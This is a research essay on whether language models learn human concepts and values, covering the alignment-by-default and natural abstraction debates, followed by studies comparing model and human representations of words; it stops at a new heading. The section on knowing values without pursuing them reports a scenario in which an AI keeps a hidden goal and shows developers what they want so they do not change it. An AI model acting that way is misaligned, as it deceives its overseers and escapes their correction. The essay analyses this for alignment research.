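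Soares also argues that an AI may lack the mechanisms behind human kindness. People may model others with the same parts of the brain that they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain is painful. An AI could represent human pain in a form unrelated to whatever guides its own behaviour. Even if an AI did become kind, it could notice that it is kind only when it sees a smiling person, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the kindness instead of extending it to people out of sight. Soares considers these particular stories implausible and uses them only to show how much could depend on small differences.

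Most of these objections are about whether an AI would be kind, not whether it would have the concept of kindness. A language model can learn from text how long people stay patient and what they regard as cheating, so it doesn't need to reinvent human kindness. Soares's case is much stronger for a learner that has no human data and has to develop its concepts by interacting with other agents.

### Text full of judgements

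Human writing contains many evaluations, in reviews, apologies, court judgments and gossip. To predict how a written quarrel will continue, a model has to estimate what each person wants and would find insulting. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) therefore expects any efficient model of human behaviour to represent human values fairly explicitly.

Another commenter objected that the values people proclaim are often very different from the ones they act on. The reply was that a good predictor needs both, because people use their proclaimed values to understand themselves, and this affects what they do. Working out what someone would value after more thought may even help, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. This is a good argument for expecting a language model to represent values, but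 it implies many representations, for different people and different senses of "values".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, doubts that AI systems' internal representations will resemble ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right at 10–20%. If he is, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable.

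Yudkowsky's own comment under the essay is less sweeping. He expects AI systems to share some of our concepts for predicting the natural world, such as "electron", but to differ more in their concepts of actions. He expects the largest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the learner. For example, what is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He considers human values heavily reflective.

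However, what is reflective for us needn't be reflective for an AI. A model can learn from the outside that humans dislike pain, as a fact about humans. One commenter notes that we could in principle learn what an alien species values without using any of the mental processes we use to think about ourselves. Another adds that an AI with wholly alien concepts couldn't learn science from our books either, because it wouldn't understand them. Yudkowsky's point may still matter in situations nobody has written about, where a person can imagine how they would feel but a model has to extrapolate from what people have said about other situations.

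### What people approve of

In a comment on *Alignment By Default*, Chris Leong points out that a network that learns human values will also learn many related concepts, such as what various groups say about values. If developers train it on people's statements or ratings, one of these concepts may fit the data better than human values do, and this becomes more likely the more such concepts there are. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

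Training could favour the wrong concept if raters sometimes approve of bad answers. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 answers. In 950 cases, they approve of an answer if and only if it is good for people. The other 50 answers are flattering or misleading, and the raters approve of them although they are bad for people. The raters also press the wrong button at random 10% of the time. A network that predicts ratings using the concept "what raters approve of" will get about 900 right, while one that uses "what is good for people" will get only about 860, because it is right in 90% of the 950 cases but only 10% of the 50.

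Random errors lower both scores but don't hide the difference between them. A small number of ratings could hide it. With 20 ratings, we would expect the two concepts to disagree in only one case, so training might not favor approval. But 20 ratings might also fail to rule out much cruder concepts, such as "polite" or "long". It is therefore hard to find a dataset large enough to single out what is good for people but too small to reveal what raters approve of.

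Wentworth's view that natural abstractions have few close neighbours does little to answer Leong's objection, because approval is also a natural abstraction. Wentworth expects most simple measures of human values to be closer to some other natural concept than to human values. If the measure is what people call ethical on Twitter, for example, that concept probably has something to do with signalling. Leong suggested training with the concepts of what people say temporarily removed, though he doubted that it would work.

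The phrase "human values" also has several meanings. Another commenter mentioned that when he fasts, he wants to eat but has decided not to, and that he would like a robot to respect his decision. Wentworth replied that people have long distinguished desires from decisions, which suggests that both are natural abstractions. If so, the network has two good candidates for what the man values, his desire to eat and his decision not to.

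### Knowing values without pursuing them

An AI can understand human values accurately without pursuing them, much as a fraudster can understand what his victims hope for. Training a network to predict people rewards it for representing their goals, but not for adopting them.

Further training may not fix this. In a comment under *Alignment By Default*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers a system that already has an accurate concept of whatever its developers are rewarding. The system could adopt that concept as its goal, or it could keep a different goal and use the concept to work out what its developers want to see, so that they don't change it. It would behave the same way during training in either case. Hubinger thinks that learning the concept early makes this kind of deception more likely. Wentworth mostly agreed, though he would classify the problem differently. In the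 post, he names deception as the main failure he expects, including cases where a system has only learned to look as if it does what we want.

Yudkowsky also treats this as a separate problem. In his comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he doubts that developers can reliably give a machine-learning system the goal they intend, even if it has the right concept. He guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this point. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to reliably instill an intended goal either. One of his hopes is to find the part of an AI that searches for plans and give it a new target.

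*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* similarly distinguishes capability from disposition. According to the essay, sufficiently advanced AI systems will probably be able to extend human concepts to new situations the way we would want, but the greater concern is whether they will be disposed to do so.

If developers could find an accurate concept of human values inside a network, they might still use it to check the system's plans or as the target Wentworth has in mind. But he warned in *Alignment By Default* that we might not recognise the concept even if we saw it, because we don't know what kind of thing human values are.

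### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth has since become more explicit about this uncertainty. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025), he writes that we don't know what human values are or "even whether they're A Thing at all". He distinguishes a person's values, which are roughly what they yearn for when they imagine it, from goodness, which is the messages people spread about what others should value. He doesn't give a new probability, but this position is much less confident than a 70% chance that networks will have a simple representation of human values.

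Commenters objected that the line between values and goodness isn't so clear. A 12-year-old may sincerely love a style of clothing because people she admires wear it. Wentworth accepts that such a preference becomes part of her values once the clothes themselves trigger the feeling. Another commenter considers helping sick friends one of his values, although he feels no yearning to bring them groceries and mostly finds it annoying. So "human values" can mean desires, the principles a person endorses or the standards of a community. Text contains evidence about all three, but is probably a better guide to community standards than to desires people are ashamed of.

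In *Dialogue* (Dalrymple and Alfour, 2026), David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models seem to have grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good, instead of merely mirroring human values. From 2016 to 2023, he took game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop without moral ability. He still thinks it can, but now believes the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. According to Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he now considers it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

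Alfour replies that neither humans nor language models have discovered a natural abstraction of good. If morality were like calculus, he would expect an agreed definition and classes of solved problems, but people are still divided over abortion and euthanasia. Dalrymple answers that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he regards the rule of law and animal welfare as similar partial successes. Alfour's standard seems too strict a test of whether people share a concept, since they share the concept "dog" without agreeing on a definition. But persistent disagreement about abortion is evidence against a shared way of weighing moral considerations.

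Dalrymple's evidence comes largely from long conversations with language models, and he thinks existing benchmarks measure the ability poorly. Alfour objects that the models' answers depend heavily on the prompt and tend to reflect the person asking. The models had also received training aimed at their values, so any good moral judgement they show isn't evidence of what a base model learns from ordinary text. Dalrymple accepts that the models often deceive users and don't reliably act on the concept he attributes to them.

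### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could test whether networks learn values or only their ingredients by training base models on writing from communities with different moral views, then asking each model about cases like the 16-year-old's. If the models identify the same considerations but reach different verdicts, Wentworth's narrower claim is probably right. If they also agree on the verdicts, that would support the stronger claim. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if the models were trained on the same web pages.

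Leong's objection suggests a different experiment. Developers could train a model on ratings in which approval always matches what is good for people, then test it on cases in which raters would approve of something harmful. If the model's answers match the raters', it has probably learned approval. Researchers could also ask a model the same question in different words. Large changes in its verdict would support Alfour, while stable verdicts would support Dalrymple.

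Soares's claim is about kindness that develops without human examples. A simulation that tests whether learners arrive at fairness by themselves could also test whether they come to care about others when doing so brings them no advantage. If they develop only reputations and contracts, he is probably right.

To find out whether a model pursues human values, researchers need to test it in situations where acting against those values could benefit it and nothing suggests that anyone is checking.

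## How far people themselves agree on abstract concepts

If two people have different ideas of fairness, a model that matches one perfectly will disagree with the other exactly as much as the first person does. So no model can match "the" human concept more closely than people's concepts match each other, which is the reason for measuring a human ceiling.

Agreement about how abstract a word is doesn't imply agreement about its meaning. Reilly and colleagues note that raters largely agree about how abstract most words are. But two people can both rate "justice" as very abstract and still disagree about whether a particular prison sentence is just.

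### Ratings and brain scans

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared 20 adults on 90 words and found that they differed more on the more abstract ones. This was true both of their ratings of how the words related in meaning and of the brain activity that each word evoked. According to Concepticon's catalogue entry for the experiment, *Concept list Wang 2021 90*, the words were Chinese nouns that ranged from physical objects to logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect", and included social and emotional concepts.

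One explanation is that sight and touch give everyone similar evidence about tables, whereas people learn "relationship" from different conversations. Another is that abstract words tend to have more meanings. The introduction to *CONcreTEXT norms*, a set of concreteness ratings for words in context, suggests this as a reason people agree less when listing properties and associations for abstract words. "Justice" may make one person think of fair treatment and another of law courts, although each knows both meanings.

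People may also appear to agree less on abstract words because their responses to them are less stable, even if they share the meanings equally well. Suppose a person's responses on two occasions correlate at 0.8 for concrete words but only 0.5 for abstract ones. If two people's underlying meanings correlate at 0.8 for both kinds of word, their measured responses will correlate at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for concrete words and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for abstract ones.

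Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, point out that Wang and Bi didn't test for this. Botch and Finn used brain scans of 45 people who each listened to the same four stories. They selected the 30% most concrete and 30% most abstract nouns in the stories and estimated each person's typical brain pattern for each group of nouns. They then tried to identify people by matching their pattern in one story to their pattern in another.

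On average across brain regions, the pattern for concrete words identified the right person 14% of the time and the pattern for abstract words 6.4%, compared with 2.2% for guessing. The pattern was more reliable for concrete words in 72 of the 200 regions and more reliable for abstract words in none.

Wang and Bi and Botch and Finn both found that abstract patterns differ more between people, even though concrete words were the ones that distinguished individuals in Botch and Finn's experiment. Botch and Finn also found that abstract patterns vary more within the same person, and they conclude that unstable representations explain more of the disagreement than private meanings do.

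However, the researchers measured responses to groups of words. The stories rarely repeated the same nouns, so they also sorted the nouns into clusters of related meaning, such as a food cluster with "bread" and "cheese". A person's brain patterns for two concrete clusters were more alike than their patterns for the same abstract cluster in two stories. Concrete words may therefore share a general brain signature, perhaps because they are easy to picture, and this signature would be weak evidence that two people have the same idea of bread. Abstract words may also produce less stable patterns partly because their meaning can depend heavily on the story around them.

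### The opposite result

Two conference posters contradict Wang and Bi. For *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, with 44, 44 and 23 participants, in which they scanned people's brains while the people rated how familiar 806 nouns were. Patterns of brain activity were less similar across people for more concrete nouns. In the default mode network, a set of regions active when people think about themselves, others or the past, the correlations between concreteness and similarity were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The result held after they controlled for several differences between the words, including frequency and the age at which people learn them.

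For *Greater fidelity of neural patterns during reading is associated with lower frequency* (2025), McCabe, Rothlein and colleagues scanned 32 people as they read 160 words four times each. In several regions involved in language and meaning, neural patterns for less concrete words were again more reproducible from person to person.

The results may differ partly because the experiments measure agreement differently. Mazurchuk and colleagues found that abstract nouns tend to engage brain regions involved in social and emotional processing. If "loyalty" and "guilt" activate these regions in almost everyone, the brain patterns for each word will look similar across people, even if they disagree about what loyalty requires. Ratings of how words relate to each other, such as Wang and Bi's, are more likely to reveal that disagreement. But this can't be the whole explanation, because McCabe and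 colleagues also compared the relations between words, and their result agrees with Mazurchuk's.

The tasks also differ. A person can rate how familiar a word is without thinking much about its meaning, but following a story requires working out what each word means in context. The choice of words may matter just as much, since a list of abstract nouns that are mostly emotion words could give a different result from one full of logical terms like "effect". Lists also often lack highly abstract words, as *Concreteness/abstractness ratings for two-character Chinese words in MELD-SCH* describes, and the resulting narrow range of concreteness can weaken a correlation.

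The brain evidence doesn't settle whether abstract meanings vary more from person to person than concrete ones, because Wang and Bi had only 20 participants and a poster deserves less weight than a full paper. The evidence from ratings and lists of properties favours Wang and Bi's view, and it is closer to what researchers usually compare with a model.

### Different versions of "finch"

People differ even in what they mean by common concrete nouns. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked each about one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so people weren't just guessing.

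The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, allowing for the answers that people changed. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The estimated probability that two random people share a version was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement between people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%. These figures are puzzling because each question had only two answers. If 45 of 90 people choose the penguin and 45 choose the whale, about half of all pairs still agree, and any other split gives more agreement. A simple agreement rate therefore couldn't fall to 33%, so the number of versions is easier to interpret.

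It is also debatable whether each version is a different concept. Two people may know the same facts about ostriches, but one may compare animals by size and the other by ancestry. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity judgements depend on which aspects people compare. To check their result, they asked another 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features of the same animals and politicians, and found a similar number of versions.

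Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich, but not about whether he is interesting. So people can disagree a good deal about things they have all seen when asked to evaluate them. Moral concepts are largely evaluative, so people may disagree about those too.

People were also poor at noticing the variation. For most questions, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or 80%. Researchers who write test questions about fairness may well make the same mistake, so they need to measure agreement instead of assuming it.

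### Word meanings in different languages

If visible things have natural boundaries that everyone perceives, words for them should match well across languages. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this with 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They took translations from a database of northern Eurasian languages and used word vectors learned from each language's Wikipedia.

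Thompson and colleagues compared each word's neighbours across languages. In English, for example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (a similarity of 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of these words have similarities of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau". For each meaning, they correlated the neighbours' similarities in the two languages, repeated this starting from the other language, and averaged the two correlations.

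Concreteness had no statistically significant effect on these alignment scores. Numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. Natural kinds and artefacts scored much lower as groups. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. These scores are less concerning given that the same English words averaged just 0.53 when the researchers compared two collections of English text.

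Thompson and colleagues explain the pattern by the internal structure of each domain. Most words for close relatives differ along a few dimensions, such as gender and generation, so "daughter" has a clear place in relation to "son" and "mother". Counting gives "five" and "ten" the same relation as "cinco" and "diez". The word "feather" doesn't belong to a system like this. The decimal system is a cultural invention, but once people adopt it, they can differ little in what they mean by "seven".

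The scores measure how people use words in writing, which only partly reflects what they mean by them. For 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, the scores correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were. But language models also learn from written usage, so the result is a useful guide to where models trained on different languages might agree.

In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found that more concrete words had more similar meanings across languages. They compared Wikipedia text in 35 languages, and English essays by 38,500 learners who spoke those languages. Because the essays were all in English, their words did not need to be translated. Across ten groups of words ranked by concreteness, the correlation between concreteness and similarity of meaning was 0.82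 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the essays.

These are correlations over ten group averages, so concreteness may be a much weaker predictor for individual words. Lewis and colleagues say that it explains only part of the variation. They attribute the conflict with Thompson's result to the choice of words and comparisons. They sampled 10,000 words at random, whereas Thompson and colleagues chose theirs from 21 domains, which probably gave words for numbers and relatives more weight than they have among abstract words generally. Lewis and colleagues also compared all pairs of words, while the earlier study used only close neighbours.

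Both results can be true, since abstract words as a whole may vary more in meaning between languages than concrete ones, even if a few tightly organised kinds of abstract concept vary less than the concepts of dogs and feathers.

### Moral concepts in different communities

Rules about violence, sharing and duties to relatives occur in societies all over the world, but societies can draw the boundaries of a shared category differently. For example, two societies may both condemn theft but disagree about whether taking a brother's tools without asking is theft.

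Translated words can also differ in how favourable they are. Thompson and colleagues give the example of "impressed", which is clearly positive in English, and the Italian "impressionato", which is less so. If a moral term differs in this way, people in two countries could apply it to the same actions but condemn them to different degrees.

The relations between moral concepts and other concepts may vary even more. Lewis and colleagues found that words form similar clusters in different languages, such as a cluster of words about spiritual beings, but the distances between clusters vary widely. The gap in cross-language agreement between near and distant relations was larger than the gap between concrete and abstract words. If this pattern extends to moral words, fairness may be close to justice across languages, while the distance from either to religion or family varies.

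Shared culture also predicts shared meanings. Thompson and colleagues compared societies on 92 non-linguistic cultural traits and found that word meanings aligned more closely between the languages of more similar cultures, even after controlling for geography and the languages' history. Marti and colleagues cite earlier research in which moral concepts and moral language differed between people in the same country with different political views.

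None of this directly shows how far people in different cultures would agree on whether a particular act is unfair or harmful. To find out, researchers would need to give the same cases to people in many societies and ask for their verdicts and their reasons. The answers would show whether people agree more on the ingredients of moral judgement than on its conclusions, as Wentworth expects. Researchers would also have to recruit beyond the usual participants. Banks and colleagues note that the field relies on Western, educated and wealthy populations, and criticise the assumption that the average responses of young adults apply to everyone.

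### The effect of averaging

Researchers usually compare a model with the average judgement of many people and take the human ceiling from the agreement between two group averages. These averages can agree closely even when individuals don't. Suppose that two individuals' ratings correlate at r on average and that their deviations from the shared pattern are independent. The expected correlation between the averages of two groups of n people is then

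nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. It gives the following ceilings for a well-shared set of concepts and a poorly shared one:

| People in each group | Ceiling if individuals correlate at 0.3 | Ceiling if individuals correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

With 100 people in each group, the two ceilings are almost the same, although agreement between individuals is three times as high for one set of concepts as for the other. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that people share both sets almost perfectly.

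The ceiling is lower when one person is compared with the average of the others, as McCabe and colleagues did with brain patterns. A typical person would correlate with the average of 100 others at about 0.54 for the first set and 0.30 for the second. A model that scores 0.6 on the second set is far below the group ceiling of 0.92, but it correlates with the average more strongly than most people do. Whether 0.6 is a good score depends on whether we want the model to resemble an individual or the group as a whole.

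Averaging people's ratings makes sense if the differences between them are errors, such as slips of attention, but it is misleading if they reflect different concepts. Suppose that 100 people rate how fair it is to divide a bonus equally or by effort, on a scale from 1 to 7. Sixty give equal shares a 7 and division by effort a 1, while the other forty give the opposite ratings. The averages are 4.6 for equal shares and 3.4 for effort. If the group is split in half at random, both halves will almost always rate equal shares higher on average, so the ranking looks reliable. But forty people hold the opposite view, and nobody has the mild preference the averages suggest.

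Marti and colleagues trace this concern to a 1963 warning that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant. Reporting agreement between individuals and looking for groups with different views would reveal the problem. Asking the same people again would show whether they disagree with each other or just answer inconsistently.

### Which concepts make stable targets

Numbers, calendar terms and close family relations are the best abstract concepts to test. In Thompson's comparison of two English text collections, "thirty" had an alignment score of 0.98. But researchers need to watch for words with a second use. "One" and "two" align less well than other numbers, probably because many languages also use them as grammatical markers, and the Hungarian "hét" means both "seven" and "week". A model that does poorly on such words may still have the right concept of number.

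In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had one group of people adjust cartoon faces until they looked happy, sad or ambiguous, and asked 684 others to rate the emotions in them. The raters disagreed less about whether a face was positive or negative when it was clearly happy or sad than when it was ambiguous. But their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for clearly happy faces than for ambiguous ones. So we can reasonably expect a model to distinguish joy from grief, but there may be no single correct answer to how much joy a face or a sentence expresses.

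People agree more on some social roles than on others. "Aunt" refers to a definite family relationship, at least within one kinship system, but people's concepts of particular politicians vary a lot, and their concepts of broader political roles may too. Wang and Bi's results are a reason to measure how much people agree on logical and mental concepts, such as "effect" or "belief", before treating any answer as the human one.

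People don't always agree on what is fair or harmful. Nearly everyone knows that hurting a child for fun is wrong, and a model that gets such cases wrong has missed something they know. In disputed cases, a model can match the judgements of a specific community or predict how opinion will divide. If 60% of people favour equal shares and 40% favour division by effort, a model that predicts this split has learned more about human ideas of fairness than one that always gives the majority's answer.

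## Comparing models with people

Researchers have far more human judgements about everyday objects than about abstract concepts, so objects are the natural baseline. Most of these judgements come from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and picks the one that least belongs. Two objects count as similar if people tend to pick the third object shown with them. In total, 12,340 people made 4.7 million of these choices about the 1,854 objects in the THINGS database.

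### Everyday objects

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used these choices to test LLaMA3-70B, a base model from Meta. They gave the model descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and it had to supply the word. They used descriptions because a single word like "bat" can have two meanings. They took the vector the model formed just before answering as its representation of the concept, in this case the moon. The model found the exact word 79.5% of the time when one solved example came before each description, and 89.5% of the time with 24 examples.

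To check that the model wasn't just copying, they gave it a false example that paired the test description with a random word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false word. As they added correct examples about other objects, it increasingly gave the right word.

The model's vectors identified the same odd one out as people in 52.4% of triplets. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the human ceiling was 67.7% because people often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one. The model therefore got about 56% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, got about 30% of the way.

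LLaMA3-70B did better on narrower questions. Its vectors put 90.6% of the objects in the categories people had assigned, such as animals or food. They also predicted people's ratings of specific features, such as the speed of each animal. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation was 0.82, and the weakest was for rating clothes by age.

The model did worst on triplets where people had chosen by colour or texture, which suggests that text leaves out part of what people know even about ordinary objects. Its vectors predicted activity in people's brains as they looked at pictures of the objects, but vectors built from human similarity judgements predicted it better in the regions that handle the early stages of vision.

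Xu, Zhang and colleagues also ran the word-finding task on dozens of other models. Those that found the right word more than 70% of the time organised the objects in similar ways, while those below 50% differed much more from one another. The task also worked on a wider set of words that varied in concreteness. However, a model can find the word "justice" from its definition without relating justice to other concepts as people do. The researchers leave abstract concepts to future work.

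Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. They asked each model about 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third, and turned its answers into a 30-dimensional map. They then rotated, shifted and scaled the map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and scored each model by R², the share of the variation in the human map that the fitted map explains. The best model, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.49, and the worst scored 0.03.

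Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher than base models. The largest Gemma 3 model, from Google, scored 0.46 with this training and 0.14 without it. However, LLaMA3-70B is a base model and its vectors matched people fairly well, so the low scores don't show that base models lack human-like concepts of objects. The LLaMA3-70B experiment read the vectors directly, while the Gemma 3 scores relied on answers to questions, which a base model may not answer sensibly even if it has the information.

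More capable models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's leading models in early 2026, matched people less well than several small open models did, and fastText did notably well for such a simple model.

Among the 128 objects, models matched people better on those that people rate as more concrete or more typical of their category, and worse on those whose names have several meanings. All 128 are things people can see and touch, so this result is only weak evidence about abstract concepts such as justice or theory.

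### Emotion words

Studdiford and colleagues repeated the procedure with 213 emotion words, including dread, love, alienation and rage. Because the list contains only emotion words, two systems can't appear to agree just by separating concrete words from abstract ones, as they could in the six-word example. But a model might still score fairly well by separating pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

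Largely the same traits predicted how well a model matched people on objects and on emotions. The correlation between the size of a model's vectors and its match with people was 0.54 for objects and 0.56 for emotions. For the amount of text a model can take in at once, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.31. Instruction tuning improved both matches, with a larger estimated effect for emotions (0.235) than for objects (0.135).

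These figures show which models do better, but not how well they do. If every model's R² were 0.2 lower on emotions than on objects, the correlations with vector size would be the same. So the experiment doesn't show that models match people as well on emotions as on objects. It does suggest that developers who want a closer match on emotions don't need a different kind of model from the one that works for objects.

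### Arousal, smell and movement

People can also rate words one aspect at a time. For "flower", they might rate how exciting it is, how much they experience it by smell, and how much through movements of the torso. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for such ratings, and compared them with published human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as arousal and how easily a word brings an image to mind, didn't refer to a particular sense or body part. Six were sensory and five were motor.

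The researchers compared the models with individual people as well as with averages. For each dimension, they tested whether agreement between a model and a person was lower than agreement between two people.

| Kind of dimension | Comparisons in which the model did not fall detectably short |
|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for many of these successes. It had no detectable shortfall on the seven dimensions in the first group, on four of the six sensory dimensions, or on two of the five motor dimensions.

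RSA, which combines all the dimensions of one kind, gave similar results. For the OpenAI models, agreement was only slightly lower on sensory dimensions than on the first group, but about 0.2 lower on motor dimensions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both.

The experiment compares dimensions of meaning, not abstract words with concrete ones. People can rate both "flower" and "justice" for arousal and for smell. The main results pool all the words, so high agreement on arousal could come mostly from concrete words such as "flower", "knife" and "puppy". A match on arousal also doesn't show much about the concept of justice, since a model could predict exactly how exciting people find the word without capturing what it means.

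These models did worst on sight, touch and movement, contrary to the common expectation that models learn best about things we can see. This is probably because people often write about their feelings but seldom describe what their torso does when they pick a flower.

Xu, Peng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, matched people better on visual dimensions than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did. But GPT-4 and Gemini are also newer, so training on images may not fully explain the difference. Studdiford and colleagues found no such benefit for the objects they studied. After they controlled for other differences between models, training on images was associated with an R² about 0.1 lower, though few of their models had been trained on images.

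### The role of concreteness

Models learn which words are concrete without being trained to do so, as Köper and Schulte im Walde's automatic ratings showed. If people also sort words by concreteness, some of the agreement between models and people will come from that distinction. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much.

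The researchers chose 40 German nouns that were fairly close in meaning but varied in concreteness, such as the words for body, face and figure. Forty nouns form 9,880 triplets, and 40 people each picked the odd one out in 247 of them. The researchers didn't mention concreteness until after this task, when they asked the same people to rate each word for it.

The distances in the models' vectors correlated with those in the human choices at 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for fastText. Two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 0.24 and 0.37, and GPT-2, from 2019, reached 0.14. The nouns' concreteness ratings alone correlated with the human choices at 0.53, after the researchers allowed for word length, frequency and spelling. A single rating per noun therefore predicted people's choices about as well as word2vec's vectors, which use hundreds of numbers per noun.

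To remove concreteness from the vectors, Iaia and colleagues predicted each number in a noun's vector from the noun's concreteness score and subtracted the prediction. This reduced the vectors' agreement with people by 20.6% on average. For word2vec the reduction was 26%, which would leave its agreement at about 0.39. Removing word length, frequency or spelling similarity reduced agreement by at most 7.6%.

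The researchers conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. Convergence on concreteness is well supported, but the claim about other dimensions is too strong, because nearly 80% of the agreement remained and something must account for it. Length and spelling matter little, but they aren't part of a word's meaning, so many other possibilities are still open. A rough calculation from the published correlations also suggests that concreteness explains only a small part of the agreement. Holding rated concreteness constant lowers word2vec's correlation with people only from 0.53 to about 0.47.

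However, some information about concreteness probably remained in the vectors. The method removes only what a straight-line relationship can predict, and it relied on automatic ratings that correlate at 0.86 with the participants' ratings. On the other hand, the researchers picked nouns that varied in concreteness and little else, so concreteness might explain less on a more ordinary list.

The test has other limits. For BERT and GPT-2, the researchers used each word's vector before the model had processed it in any context, so the low scores show little about how well these models handle sentences. Only one person judged each triplet, so the data can't show how often people agree with each other, which is the usual ceiling for a model's score.

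The researchers chose only eight of the 40 nouns for being abstract, so only 28 of the 780 possible pairs match two of these nouns. The overall correlation of 0.53 therefore shows almost nothing about whether word2vec and people agree on how abstract nouns relate to each other.

### Describing abstract words

A test that uses only abstract words avoids this problem. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people.

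For one task, people had written down whatever came to mind for 296 abstract German nouns. The models received English versions of 293 of them and had to produce four properties for each. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Each answer belongs to one of four categories:

- Sensorimotor: things a person can sense or do, such as a hug.
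- Social: other people and dealings with them, such as friends.
- Internal: feelings, motives and thoughts, such as joy.
- Verbal association: words with a looser or more abstract connection, such as sun.

Every noun then has four percentages, one for each category. For sympathy, all four are 25%. Chlapanis and colleagues correlated each category's percentages with the human ones across all the nouns and averaged the four correlations. They used Pearson's correlation, which, unlike Spearman's, uses the percentages themselves, not just their order.

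The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.375, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.974. Larger or more capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26, while a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.37. Within the Gemma family, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.20 and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.27.

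Models also gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other internal states. This is separate from the low correlation, because a model that mentioned feelings half as often as people did for every noun could still have a perfect correlation. But the models often mentioned feelings for different nouns than people did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation for the internal category was only 0.16.

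The other task was a guessing game in which players gave five clues to help a partner identify a word. It used English words, 236 of them abstract, and a different set of categories. The best model reached 0.36, compared with a human ceiling of 0.91.

The game makes some simple explanations of the low scores less likely. In the property task, the models worked in English but were compared with German speakers, whereas the game involved no translation. The instructions were also nearly opposite, with participants in the property task told to list whatever came to mind spontaneously and players of the game told not to list mere associations.

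A model sorted most of the answers into categories, which is another possible source of error. On the property task, the sorting model agreed with a human expert on 67% of answers, while two people in the original study had agreed on 77%. But when a person sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014, so sorting errors can't explain a gap of 0.6.

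In both tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with one another substantially more than with people, even though different companies built them. So the models converge on a way of describing abstract words that differs from how people describe them. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this to learning by predicting text, which rewards knowing which words go together. That is plausible, but these models were also trained to be helpful assistants, which may have taught them to answer like an encyclopedia. Giving the same tasks to base models, which lack that training, would help separate the two explanations.

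### The guessing game with concrete words

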